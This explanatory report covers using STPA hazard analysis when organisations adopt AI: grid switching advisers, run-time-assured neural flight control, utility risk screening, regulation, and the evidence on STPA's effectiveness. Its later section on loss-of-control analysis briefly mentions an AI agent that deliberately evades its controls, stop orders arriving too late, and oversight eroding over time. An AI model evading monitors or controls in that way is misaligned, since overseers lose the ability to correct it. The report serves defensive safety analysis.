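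Findings from doctors reading written cases may not apply to grid operators, and many of the studies Stein cites are more than 20 years old. Experiments in flight simulators come closer to a control room. Pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did shut it down when they got one in the simulator. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find out whether operators would overrule a tool. Operators need to be given bad advice in an exercise, and the user study of GridOptions did not do this.

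Over-reliance can have causes above the operator in the control structure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Patriot air defence system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. A later analysis found that the operators had trusted the system's identification of targets without good reason, and that their training had not sufficiently emphasised checking it independently. In the electricity example, training belongs to C-4, which runs from management to the operators, so a requirement addressed only to operators would not cover it.

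Adding a second person is a common remedy, but it may help less than it appears to on a diagram. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not protect people in the same way. This is a reason to name the person who answers for a switching decision, though a control room should avoid making its operators afraid to report mistakes.

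In slower work, a planner or safety reviewer has time to check the AI's output but may stop doing so after months of good results. Stein points out that a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort. For findings that matter to safety, he recommends that a qualified reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's output. Planners could do this for selected days, but an operator with an overloaded line often could not, so practice with deliberately wrong advice is a more realistic safeguard for real-time use.

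Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review because few organisations have used it on a large scale. The studies are enough to justify addressing over-reliance as a scenario in the assessment of every advisory tool, but they do not let an analyst predict how often it would occur in a particular control room.

### An analysis that needed a design

An analysis of a specific controller can go into much more technical detail. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) present the first use of STPA on a neural network controller with run-time safeguards, which are separate software that monitors the controller and intervenes while it operates. They planned a hypothetical test in which the network would steer one aircraft into formation with another. They note that traditional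 testing might take hundreds of billions of hours to show that an autonomous controller is safe.

The main safeguard is a filter between the network and the aircraft. If the network wants to send the command *u*_des, the filter finds the closest command *u* that satisfies every safety condition:

minimise ‖*u*_des − *u*‖² subject to *BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

Here *x* is the state of the aircraft, including its position and speed, and each *BC*ᵢ protects one safety margin *h*ᵢ, such as the distance to the other aircraft beyond the permitted minimum. The condition has the form:

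*BC*ᵢ = d*h*ᵢ/d*t* + *α*(*h*ᵢ) ≥ 0

The function *α* is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin, so the margin can shrink quickly when the aircraft are far apart, only slowly as they get closer, and not at all when it reaches zero. If the network's command already meets the conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The filter applies the same conditions to every command, so its protection does not depend on how often the network is wrong, but it needs correct information about both aircraft and an accurate model of how they move. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of GPS among the scenarios that could bring the aircraft too close together. The plan also includes a monitor that hands control to a human safety pilot if quantities such as airspeed or roll exceed their limits, and the pilot can take over at any time.

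This required more information than the fact that AI would have bounded control of an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues had two candidate test aircraft, lists of variables the monitor might track, and rules such as keeping the following aircraft's nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail at close range. They limited the test to daylight, good weather and two aircraft in formation.

Even so, their hazards could have come from a class-level analysis. One hazard, that an aircraft violates minimum separation, applies with or without a neural network. They also did the work before anyone had trained the network for the test, in order to find requirements for the design. So there is a useful stage between a class of AI and a finished product, when an organisation has a design but no test results. A grid company could decide from the overlay alone that any AI with control of switches must have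 an independent filter that blocks overloads, but it could specify the filter's margins only once it had a design.

### Requirements, questions, tests and refusals

Thomas distinguishes structural changes, such as adding a feedback path or removing a controller, from behavioural changes, such as changing what a controller must do and when. For the switching tool, the broad scenarios already lead to several requirements of both kinds.

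| Subject | Requirement | Scenario it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The tool's account must not be able to send switching commands | A substation receives a command that no operator sent |
| Timing | The tool must deliver its advice in time for a study, or mark it as too late to check | Operators switch without checking |
| Feedback | Operators must be able to see measured line loading without using the tool | Operators no longer see the raw data |
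| Feedback | Each recommendation must show the switch positions it assumes | The tool and the study share the same wrong position |
| Responsibility | A named engineer must compare predicted and measured loading and be able to withdraw the tool | Nobody notices that the advice is getting worse |

"Operators must check every recommendation" would be a weak requirement by itself. Stein's evidence suggests that people check less as they come to trust a tool, and on a difficult shift there may be no time to check anything. The requirement becomes more useful if the company provides time for a study, gives operators practice with bad advice, and monitors how often they check.

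Scenarios that the organisation can't settle alone become questions for suppliers:

- Which parts of the grid, and which of its limits, does the tool leave out?
- What does it recommend when a switch position is missing or contradictory?
- Does it use the same grid model as the control room's study function?
- Who can update it, and can the company refuse or reverse an update?
- What records does it keep, so that the company can later reconstruct why it made a recommendation?

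These questions are more useful than asking whether the tool is accurate, since a supplier can answer that with an average from easy cases. The company will need to test some of the answers. It could replay past overloads, including nights when measurements were missing, and feed in wrong switch positions to see whether the tool detects them. It could also have ordinary shift crews use the tool in a simulator, include some bad recommendations, and switch the tool off halfway through an event. The crew exercises could use scripted recommendations, so the company can start them before it has bought a tool.

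An organisation can refuse some uses of AI without testing a product. It should not let one tool both propose a layout and provide the only confirmation that the layout is safe, and it should not connect an advisory tool through an account that can operate switches. Each refusal should state the condition that would reverse it, such as an independent check or a restricted account, so that it doesn't become a general ban on AI.

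Other refusals are harder to justify. Refusing real-time advice that operators have no time to check may not be safer, because on the worst nights they may already switch without a study, and an unchecked recommendation from a good tool could be better than an unaided guess. The company can identify this decision from the class-level analysis, but to make it, the company needs the tests to compare the tool's errors with its operators' errors.

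### Screening by consequence

Many organisations will want something simpler. Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden have published a five-step guide for US electric utilities, the *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). The utility starts with a business problem, matches it to an entry in a catalogue of AI uses, and then answers questions about risk, data, money, staff, regulation and objectives. The last two steps cover implementation and safeguards. A utility can complete a first risk assessment in a single session.

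The catalogue sorts uses into four levels of consequence, from low to highest, by what could happen if the AI failed. It also records how mature each technology is. A utility then scores the possible effects of its chosen use from 0 to 5 in nine categories, including safety, outages, equipment damage and reputation. A total of up to 15 counts as low risk, 16 to 30 as medium, and 31 to 45 as high.

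Adding the scores can hide a severe consequence. A use that scored the maximum for loss of service, length of outage and safety, and zero for everything else, would total 15 and count as low risk. In practice, an accident that killed people would also score for cost and reputation, so a careful team would probably reach a higher total. The workbook would still be safer with a rule that a safety score of 5 can never produce a low rating.

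The level assigned to a switching tool depends heavily on context. Software that optimises switching sequences is in the low level when it is used to plan maintenance work, where staff have plenty of time to review its output. Software that calculates switching sequences during an outage is in the high level. Recommendations to control-room operators during complex events are in the highest level, under fully autonomous control, although operators can still reject them. A team could justify any of the three levels. With an overlay, the team would decide from the facts of its own plant, because each entry records the recipient, the tool's authority and the review time.

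Some of the low ratings also depend on safeguards that adoption might remove. Jones and colleagues rate AI that monitors equipment health as low partly because periodic inspections continue whatever the AI reports. If a utility later reduced its inspections because the AI seemed reliable, that reason for the low rating would no longer hold. An overlay entry would record the inspections as an assumption and show which decision relied on them.

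Cognito covers a good deal that the overlay leaves out, including whether a utility has usable data and people able to maintain the software, which it may lack even with an excellent map of its control structure. The workbook also covers what will happen if the utility does not adopt AI, and separates failures of availability, accuracy and speed, which is a useful prompt for step 4. A utility could combine the two methods by using the catalogue to find and prioritise possible uses, then applying the overlay to any that involve a safety constraint, whatever their total score.

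### What regulators require

Nuclear regulators already have rules for automation that apply to much of this. According to Stein, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance calls for an explicit justification of each decision to automate, an evaluation of the monitoring work it creates, and evidence that operators can take over if the automation fails. An overlay entry for a nuclear plant, with its scenarios and requirements, would provide much of this material. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance covers human factors and explainability, and matches the scrutiny of an AI system to its risk. Adelard's report for the UK regulator similarly sorts AI by its authority to act.

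Stein objects that this guidance covers how regulators should judge other people's automation but offers little on their own. A regulator might use AI to check whether a thousand-page safety submission meets the rules. If the software missed a problem, the reviewer could take the absence of a flag as a pass. Stein recommends that regulators track how often their staff accept or change the AI's findings, and that they occasionally insert errors to see whether staff notice. Analysing an overlay that includes the regulator will lead to the same concern, since the AI would stand between the regulator and its feedback from the plant.

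The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage the system's risks, document it, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use it will have to assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

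It may not be obvious whether a tool that recommends switching actions is a safety component. Tracing the recommendation to the operators' command and then to an overload would help a company and its supplier argue the point, though it would not decide the legal question. A company that waits for the deadline may also find that its contract gives it no right to the supplier's logs or documents.

The Federation of American Scientists found that no process existed for assessing proposals to use AI in nuclear command systems, through which leaders receive warning of an attack and control nuclear weapons. The overlay would suit the early part of such an assessment, because officials could use it to identify which warnings, decisions and orders a proposal might affect before they had a product to test. They would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and secrecy would limit who could check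 the map.

### When to redo the map

Jones and colleagues suggest that utilities return to their assessment periodically, for example once a year or when they consider a new use of AI. A yearly review is a sensible minimum for the overlay too, but some changes should not wait for it:

- Someone proposes an AI use that the matrix does not cover, or gives an existing tool to a new group of users
- An administrator changes what a tool can read, change or connect to
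- The organisation cuts staff, or drops a check because the tool seems reliable
- An incident or exercise involves a person, command or piece of information that is missing from the map
- Operators accept more of a tool's advice without changes, or detect fewer of the errors that testers insert

If a new version of a product does the same job with the same inputs and authority, the control structure has not changed, so the organisation does not need a new map and only has to repeat the tests of the model. It should check the job, inputs and authority itself rather than take the supplier's word, because an update could turn a tool that summarises alarms into one that also recommends what to do.

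When the structure has changed, the analysts can usually redraw only the affected control loops and revise the unsafe control actions and scenarios for those loops. They should then repeat the search for combined effects across all the flagged links, because a new tool may share a dependency with a tool that has not changed.

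## How well the method works: evidence from trials and comparisons

Most of the evidence about STPA comes from engineers' reports of trying it on real systems, and it mainly concerns the full four-step method applied to machines. There is less evidence about the first two steps alone. None of the studies below tested the overlay, so only indirect evidence and argument support it.

### Comparisons with older methods

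The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of STPA by specialists from its own staff, EASA, ICAO, NASA and Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that about 20 people took part, most of whom had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They found out which problems had since appeared in service only after finishing their analysis, so they could not fit it to a known outcome.

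The participants found flaws in design, requirements and operation that professional teams had overlooked. More than two-thirds agreed on each survey question, including whether STPA should become part of safety assessment. All the participants thought STPA was better than current methods at exposing assumptions about people and automation. About 70 FAA staff had given similarly favourable answers after three earlier classes, though one was unsure how a regulator would use the method directly.

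A survey measures opinion, and Thomas helped develop STPA. The project plan also had no comparison group that spent the same time re-examining the systems with an older method. Some of the new findings may therefore have come from having new people re-examine the systems, regardless of method.

An engine control system made by Rolls-Royce provides stronger evidence. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the system had already passed the usual reviews and two years of flight testing when engineers applied STPA to it. The engineers found a single cause that could defeat several protections at once, as well as 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and several late design changes followed. The FAA approved control systems with the same functions on other aircraft without STPA. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines in flight operations, in the way the engineers had described years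 earlier.

This prediction came true, which is stronger evidence than a favourable survey. But it is one case from a table of 60 published uses of STPA, and engineers are less likely to publish an analysis that found nothing new. It also doesn't show how many of the other predicted causes would have led to an accident.

The same table includes comparisons with two older techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Researchers at Beihang University in China concluded that neither technique had dealt effectively with the software and hardware behaviour behind 20 serious flight-safety events. The aircraft maker Embraer ran STPA in parallel with its standard methods on a smoke control system, and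 STPA revealed additional accident scenarios and hidden assumptions about how people would behave.

*Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar, 2013), written by MIT Lincoln Laboratory staff for the FAA, explains why such comparisons can make STPA look better than it is. In earlier comparisons, the STPA analysts might have started with someone else's safety analysis, in which case they had to add only one hazard to appear to have done better. The review also noted that no one had shown that STPA would find all the hazards the older methods had found.

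Harkleroad and colleagues also describe a fair test, in which separate teams would apply each method to the same system, with the same information and no contact, and their results would then be checked for overlap. They did not know of such a test but said one might exist. The 2024 aviation evaluation came closer by hiding the problems found in service from the analysts, but it mainly reported what STPA added and reported little about what it missed.

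Some users have reported gaps in what STPA covers. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner describe using STPA to plan tests of a remotely piloted Airbus A320 model with electric propellers. They found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with STPA, and could not use it to determine whether the team had chosen the right batteries, although it did prompt a discussion about battery capacity. Their project already had a separate analysis of component failures, and other organisations that adopt STPA have good reason to keep theirs. Harkleroad and colleagues similarly recommended adding STPA to the FAA's existing methods.

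The evidence on hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) is thinner. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a process point by point and asks what would happen if it departed from the design, for example through too little flow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects HAZOP for AI companies because the method assumes well-defined points with a clear intended behaviour. The research team reached this conclusion by argument, without running a HAZOP. The argument is weaker for a chemical plant, whose pipes and vessels usually do have a clear intended flow. A HAZOP could examine the plant's reactor while STPA covered the people and organisations around it.

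### Whether different analysts agree

A common objection to STPA is that the results depend on who does the analysis. This matters for the overlay because if analysts leave a party out of the control structure, they will also miss that party's possible uses of AI.

Harkleroad and colleagues reviewed an STPA of a new air traffic system that suggests speeds controllers on the ground can pass to pilots to keep aircraft properly spaced. They thought that trained analysts could repeat the early steps, from drawing the control structure to identifying unsafe control actions, but they had less confidence in the derivation of requirements. One requirement set a numerical accuracy for the positions that aircraft broadcast, and the reviewers could not tell where the numbers came from. Another was borrowed from TCAS, the collision avoidance system.

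This is encouraging for the overlay, which relies mainly on the early steps. But the reviewers examined only one analysis and did not ask a second team to repeat it, so their view of its repeatability is an expert judgement.

McCafferty and Bumgardner's experience shows how much a control structure can change even when only one team works on it. They began with a diagram of the aircraft's components and went through at least four versions. They mistook the Datalink Management Unit for a controller until the design engineers explained that it was a network switch. The team also started with five hazards and later added two, including danger to people near the propellers. If they had stopped at the second version, another team could easily have produced a different diagram and a longer list of hazards.

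The redrawing also exposed several mistaken beliefs about the aircraft. For example, every member of the team insisted that a command to roll the aircraft did not move its flaps. When they checked the documents, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code contained such a command, although it was disabled. These are one team's recollections, but they support the advice to build the model with people who know the system.

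The engine control system may provide better evidence of agreement. Thomas and Van Houdt report that several groups later tested whether trained practitioners would consistently find the system's known flaws, and that the practitioners did. Their summary does not give the number of practitioners or the proportion who succeeded. Agreement about flaws also does not establish agreement about control structures, since two analysts could find the same flaw using quite different ones.

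*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that analysts would differ and replies that STPA makes their judgements visible, so that others can check them. That is an argument about the method's design, and it holds only if someone does the checking. An organisation could collect its own data by having two small teams model the same department separately. After matching the names and level of detail, it could calculate:

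Agreement = elements in both models ÷ elements in either model

Suppose one team finds 30 elements and the other finds 36, with 24 in common. The two models contain 30 + 36 − 24 = 42 different elements, so the agreement is 24 ÷ 42, or about 57 per cent. The 18 elements that only one team found would be a good subject for the next interviews. High agreement would not prove that the models were right, since both teams might have relied on the same out-of-date procedure.

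### Training and quality control

When people complain of poor results from STPA, its developers often blame poor execution. Thomas and Young (2026) provide some data on this in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, which describes an audit of a government-funded project. Talented engineers had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. The auditors checked the work against 70 items based on SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA.

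| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| Not applicable | | 2 |

The team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of its activities. It had no experienced facilitator, formal training or plan for reviewing the work. The score is a little unfair, because SAE didn't publish the standard until March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the beginning. Even so, the project provides little evidence of how well STPA works, because the team left out most of the method.

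The audit shows that a checklist can detect a badly executed STPA. Testing whether good execution leads to better results would require comparing how many real problems high-scoring and low-scoring projects found. Without that comparison, evaluators risk blaming the analysts for every disappointing result, in which case no result could count against the method.

Another practical obstacle is that STPA needs experienced facilitators. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. Harkleroad and colleagues thought that new users needed several days of training, plus months or years of experience in safety analysis. An organisation without such people could still draw a useful control structure, but it should ask an outside specialist to review it before relying on it.

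Regulators are also short of this expertise. In 2024 the FAA had no detailed criteria for reviewing a submission based on STPA. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a project to investigate how its staff can learn to review such submissions independently. An operator that plans to use an overlay as evidence should therefore agree early with its regulator on what the overlay needs to contain.

### Why a complete list cannot be guaranteed

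Leveson claims in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA can identify early in development some "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation. The Rolls-Royce case supports this claim for one system, but it does not show that an analysis has found everything.

STPA's final result will be complete if the first list of hazards is complete and each later step divides it into parts that leave no gaps. The logic is sound, but nobody can prove that both conditions hold for a real organisation. Harkleroad and colleagues gave an example from the air traffic system, where new speed suggestions might cover other information on a controller's screen. The analysis had not identified this scenario. It had produced a general requirement that the new system must not interfere with existing ones, which was too vague to help a display designer much.

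Using a second method can expose some of the gaps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA, STECA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to an imagined AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write software. STECA, described in the section on the overlay, is a method for checking early concepts. In FRAM, analysts model work as a set of linked activities and ask how ordinary variations in several of them could combine to cause harm.

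| Method | Example of what it found | What it missed or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Published policies name someone who can widen the AI's use but nobody who can narrow it | Whether the company has such a person but has not said so |
| STPA | An order to stop the AI could come after it has already done harm | How sound controls might weaken through everyday use |
| FRAM | A reviewer who reads the AI's explanation first may check the code less independently | AI that deliberately evades its controls |

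STECA produced about 50 findings, mostly about missing information. For FRAM, the team had to drop the method's usual assumption that technology behaves with little variation, because an AI agent does not behave that way. They also discarded two FRAM findings, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

The exercise shows that people who use only STPA can miss a kind of problem that another method makes easier to see. It can't be used to rank the methods, because the same small team ran all three on the same public documents, and the company was imaginary, so nobody could check which findings were true. The team suggests using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but did not test this order.

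### Diagrams that stay still while organisations change

FRAM's most important finding for an adopting organisation is that control can weaken gradually. Over several months, staff at the imagined company grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all weaken control. A control structure drawn at the beginning would still have the right boxes and arrows at the end, even though control had weakened.

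The agent's own work can also change what counts as normal. As it writes more of the company's software, it writes more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its next work. If it consistently misses certain errors, the tests may come to miss them too. A chemical plant could have a similar problem if an AI tool drafted its start-up instructions and engineers later used those instructions to judge new drafts.

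STPA analysts number their results and link each one to a hazard. This should let them update part of an analysis when the system changes, without starting again, but only if someone notices the change. Harkleroad and colleagues did not see STPA used on a changing control structure, or on the confusing period when control passes from one arrangement to another, and listed both for future work.

Analysts can notice slow changes more easily if they record a few measurements beside the arrows in the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests tracking the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written work per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. A chemical plant could do the same for its alarm summaries by recording how often operators open the full list. If they go from opening it on most shifts to opening it on almost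 none, they have mostly stopped using it as a check, even though the model still includes the arrow.

### The lack of probabilities

STPA does not estimate how often an accident will happen. Harkleroad and colleagues pointed out that the FAA's safety process required such an estimate, so STPA could not replace that part of it. They argued that the two kinds of analysis answer different questions. An estimate can also mislead when parts of a system influence one another, because the probabilities are hard to calculate.

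McCafferty and Bumgardner report that having no probabilities to argue about helped their team, which stopped saying that an operator would never do something and began asking when an operator might. This observation comes from one project, and nobody measured whether the change led to safer tests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also declines to rank its findings, arguing that any estimate made from public documents would look more precise than it was. These reasons justify leaving numbers out of an early analysis, but an organisation that must meet a numerical limit still needs a separate calculation.

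### Time and effort

A full STPA can produce a great deal of material. For the model aircraft, McCafferty and Bumgardner examined 33 control actions and found 73 unsafe control actions, although they considered only one kind of loss scenario. Crombie's analysis of the language-processing system for executives contains 86 scenarios in which the problem lies outside the controller's decision, and more than 100 proposed mitigations. In the air traffic study, each of the nine safety constraints led to 30 to 60 requirements, for a total of 270 to 540. Many of these overlapped, and the method had no direct way to find the duplicates.

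Reports of how long STPA takes vary. McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with it, and the analysis took significantly longer than their traditional one. Thomas and Young say the US Air Force applied it in one or two weeks, following steps that begin with training, before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. Participants in the aviation evaluation thought STPA could reduce costs, and a 2014 Boeing comparison described the standard techniques as more complex and costly than STPA.

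These reports may disagree because they compare STPA with different things. A traditional hazard analysis for a flight test can be a short exercise, while certifying an airliner takes an enormous amount of work. Neither comparison closely matches the effort of an overlay, which needs a wide control structure but postpones most of the detailed scenarios.

The late changes to the Rolls-Royce system make it plausible that finding problems early saves money later, which is the usual reply to complaints about effort. A fair calculation, though, would also include the projects in which STPA took time and changed nothing. A cautious organisation could begin with one department, record the hours, and note which decisions changed as a result. McCafferty and Bumgardner also advise against perfecting each step before starting the next, because later steps quickly reveal mistakes in earlier ones.

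### Drafting an analysis with a language model

Some of this effort is writing, which language models could help with. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* discusses what they could contribute, using a household smoke alarm as an example. A model might suggest that repeated false alarms would lead people to remove the battery, a cause that engineers could overlook if they thought only about faulty sensors. But a long, fluent list of suggestions can seem complete when it isn't, so the paper recommends checking each one against an explicit model of the system. The paper discusses principles and does not measure how well any language model performed.

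*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used one language model instance to write possible loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and a second to sort them into groups. The paper warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. It did not compare the results with an analysis done without language models, so it shows that the approach is workable but not how much the language models add or miss.

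The smoke-alarm paper lists what a proper test should measure, including how many known problems a language model finds, how many false suggestions it makes and how long experts take to check them. Suppose experienced analysts have identified 40 unsafe control actions, and a model proposes 100, of which 30 match the analysts' list. The model has found 75 per cent of the known problems, and checking its other 70 suggestions at three minutes each would take three and a half hours. Some of the 70 might be real problems that the analysts missed, so people who did not write the original list should judge them.

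A model that did well in such a test might still be unable to draw an as-is control structure. If it worked from a plant's procedures, it would describe the plant as documented and leave out the operators' telephone call to the maintenance technician. It could compare documents or prepare interview questions, but someone would still have to find out how people do the work.

### Evidence about AI systems and the overlay

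*From Silos to Systems* tests whether STPA's concepts suit machine learning by applying STPA to three systems: a Dutch tool that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian controller that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The researchers used what they learned to write a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

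The researchers found that STPA's main steps worked for all three systems but needed adapting to AI that is hard to interpret or has uncertain abilities. They also reported that STPA helped them find hazards that build up from separate small problems, consider social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who could reduce it, and plan for continued monitoring. They judged these benefits by reflecting on their own work and did not compare STPA with another method.

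The three cases also rested on very different amounts of information. For the sepsis tool, the lead researcher held one preliminary meeting and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin controller, the researchers met monthly with two specialists for eight months. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Differences between the analyses could therefore come from the type of AI or from how much the researchers knew about each system.

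PHASE's developers treat differences between types of AI as central, which challenges the overlay's approach of sorting AI by its job and considering those differences later. The overlay would separate these three systems well enough, since one advises a doctor, one controls a dose and one prepares material for an artist. But it would make the same entry for a simple sepsis model whose reasoning a doctor could follow and a complex one whose reasoning nobody could, and likewise for an accurate model and a poor one.

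The reply is that both models would affect the same decision, so a hospital can work out in advance who needs to check the warning and how much time they have, and test the actual products later. This reply rests on argument, with some support from the comparison with GridOptions, which was not a blind test.

When Harkleroad and colleagues reviewed the air traffic study, they could not easily separate requirements created by the new system from those that already applied. Accurate aircraft positions, for example, might have been just as necessary before. The reviewers thought someone would have to sort the requirements by hand. The overlay might help because it starts with a model of the organisation before the change, so analysts should be able to see which links are new or altered. They would still have to judge whether an old requirement had become more important, for instance because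 AI now relied on a measurement that people used to check.

An organisation that has already adopted an AI tool could test the overlay retrospectively. It would give two teams a description of the department from before the tool arrived and the same number of hours to work. One team would use the overlay, and the other would use the organisation's normal review. People who had worked with the tool would then compare each team's findings with the problems that had occurred, counting how many problems the team found, how many it missed and how many of its warnings were about problems that did not occur.
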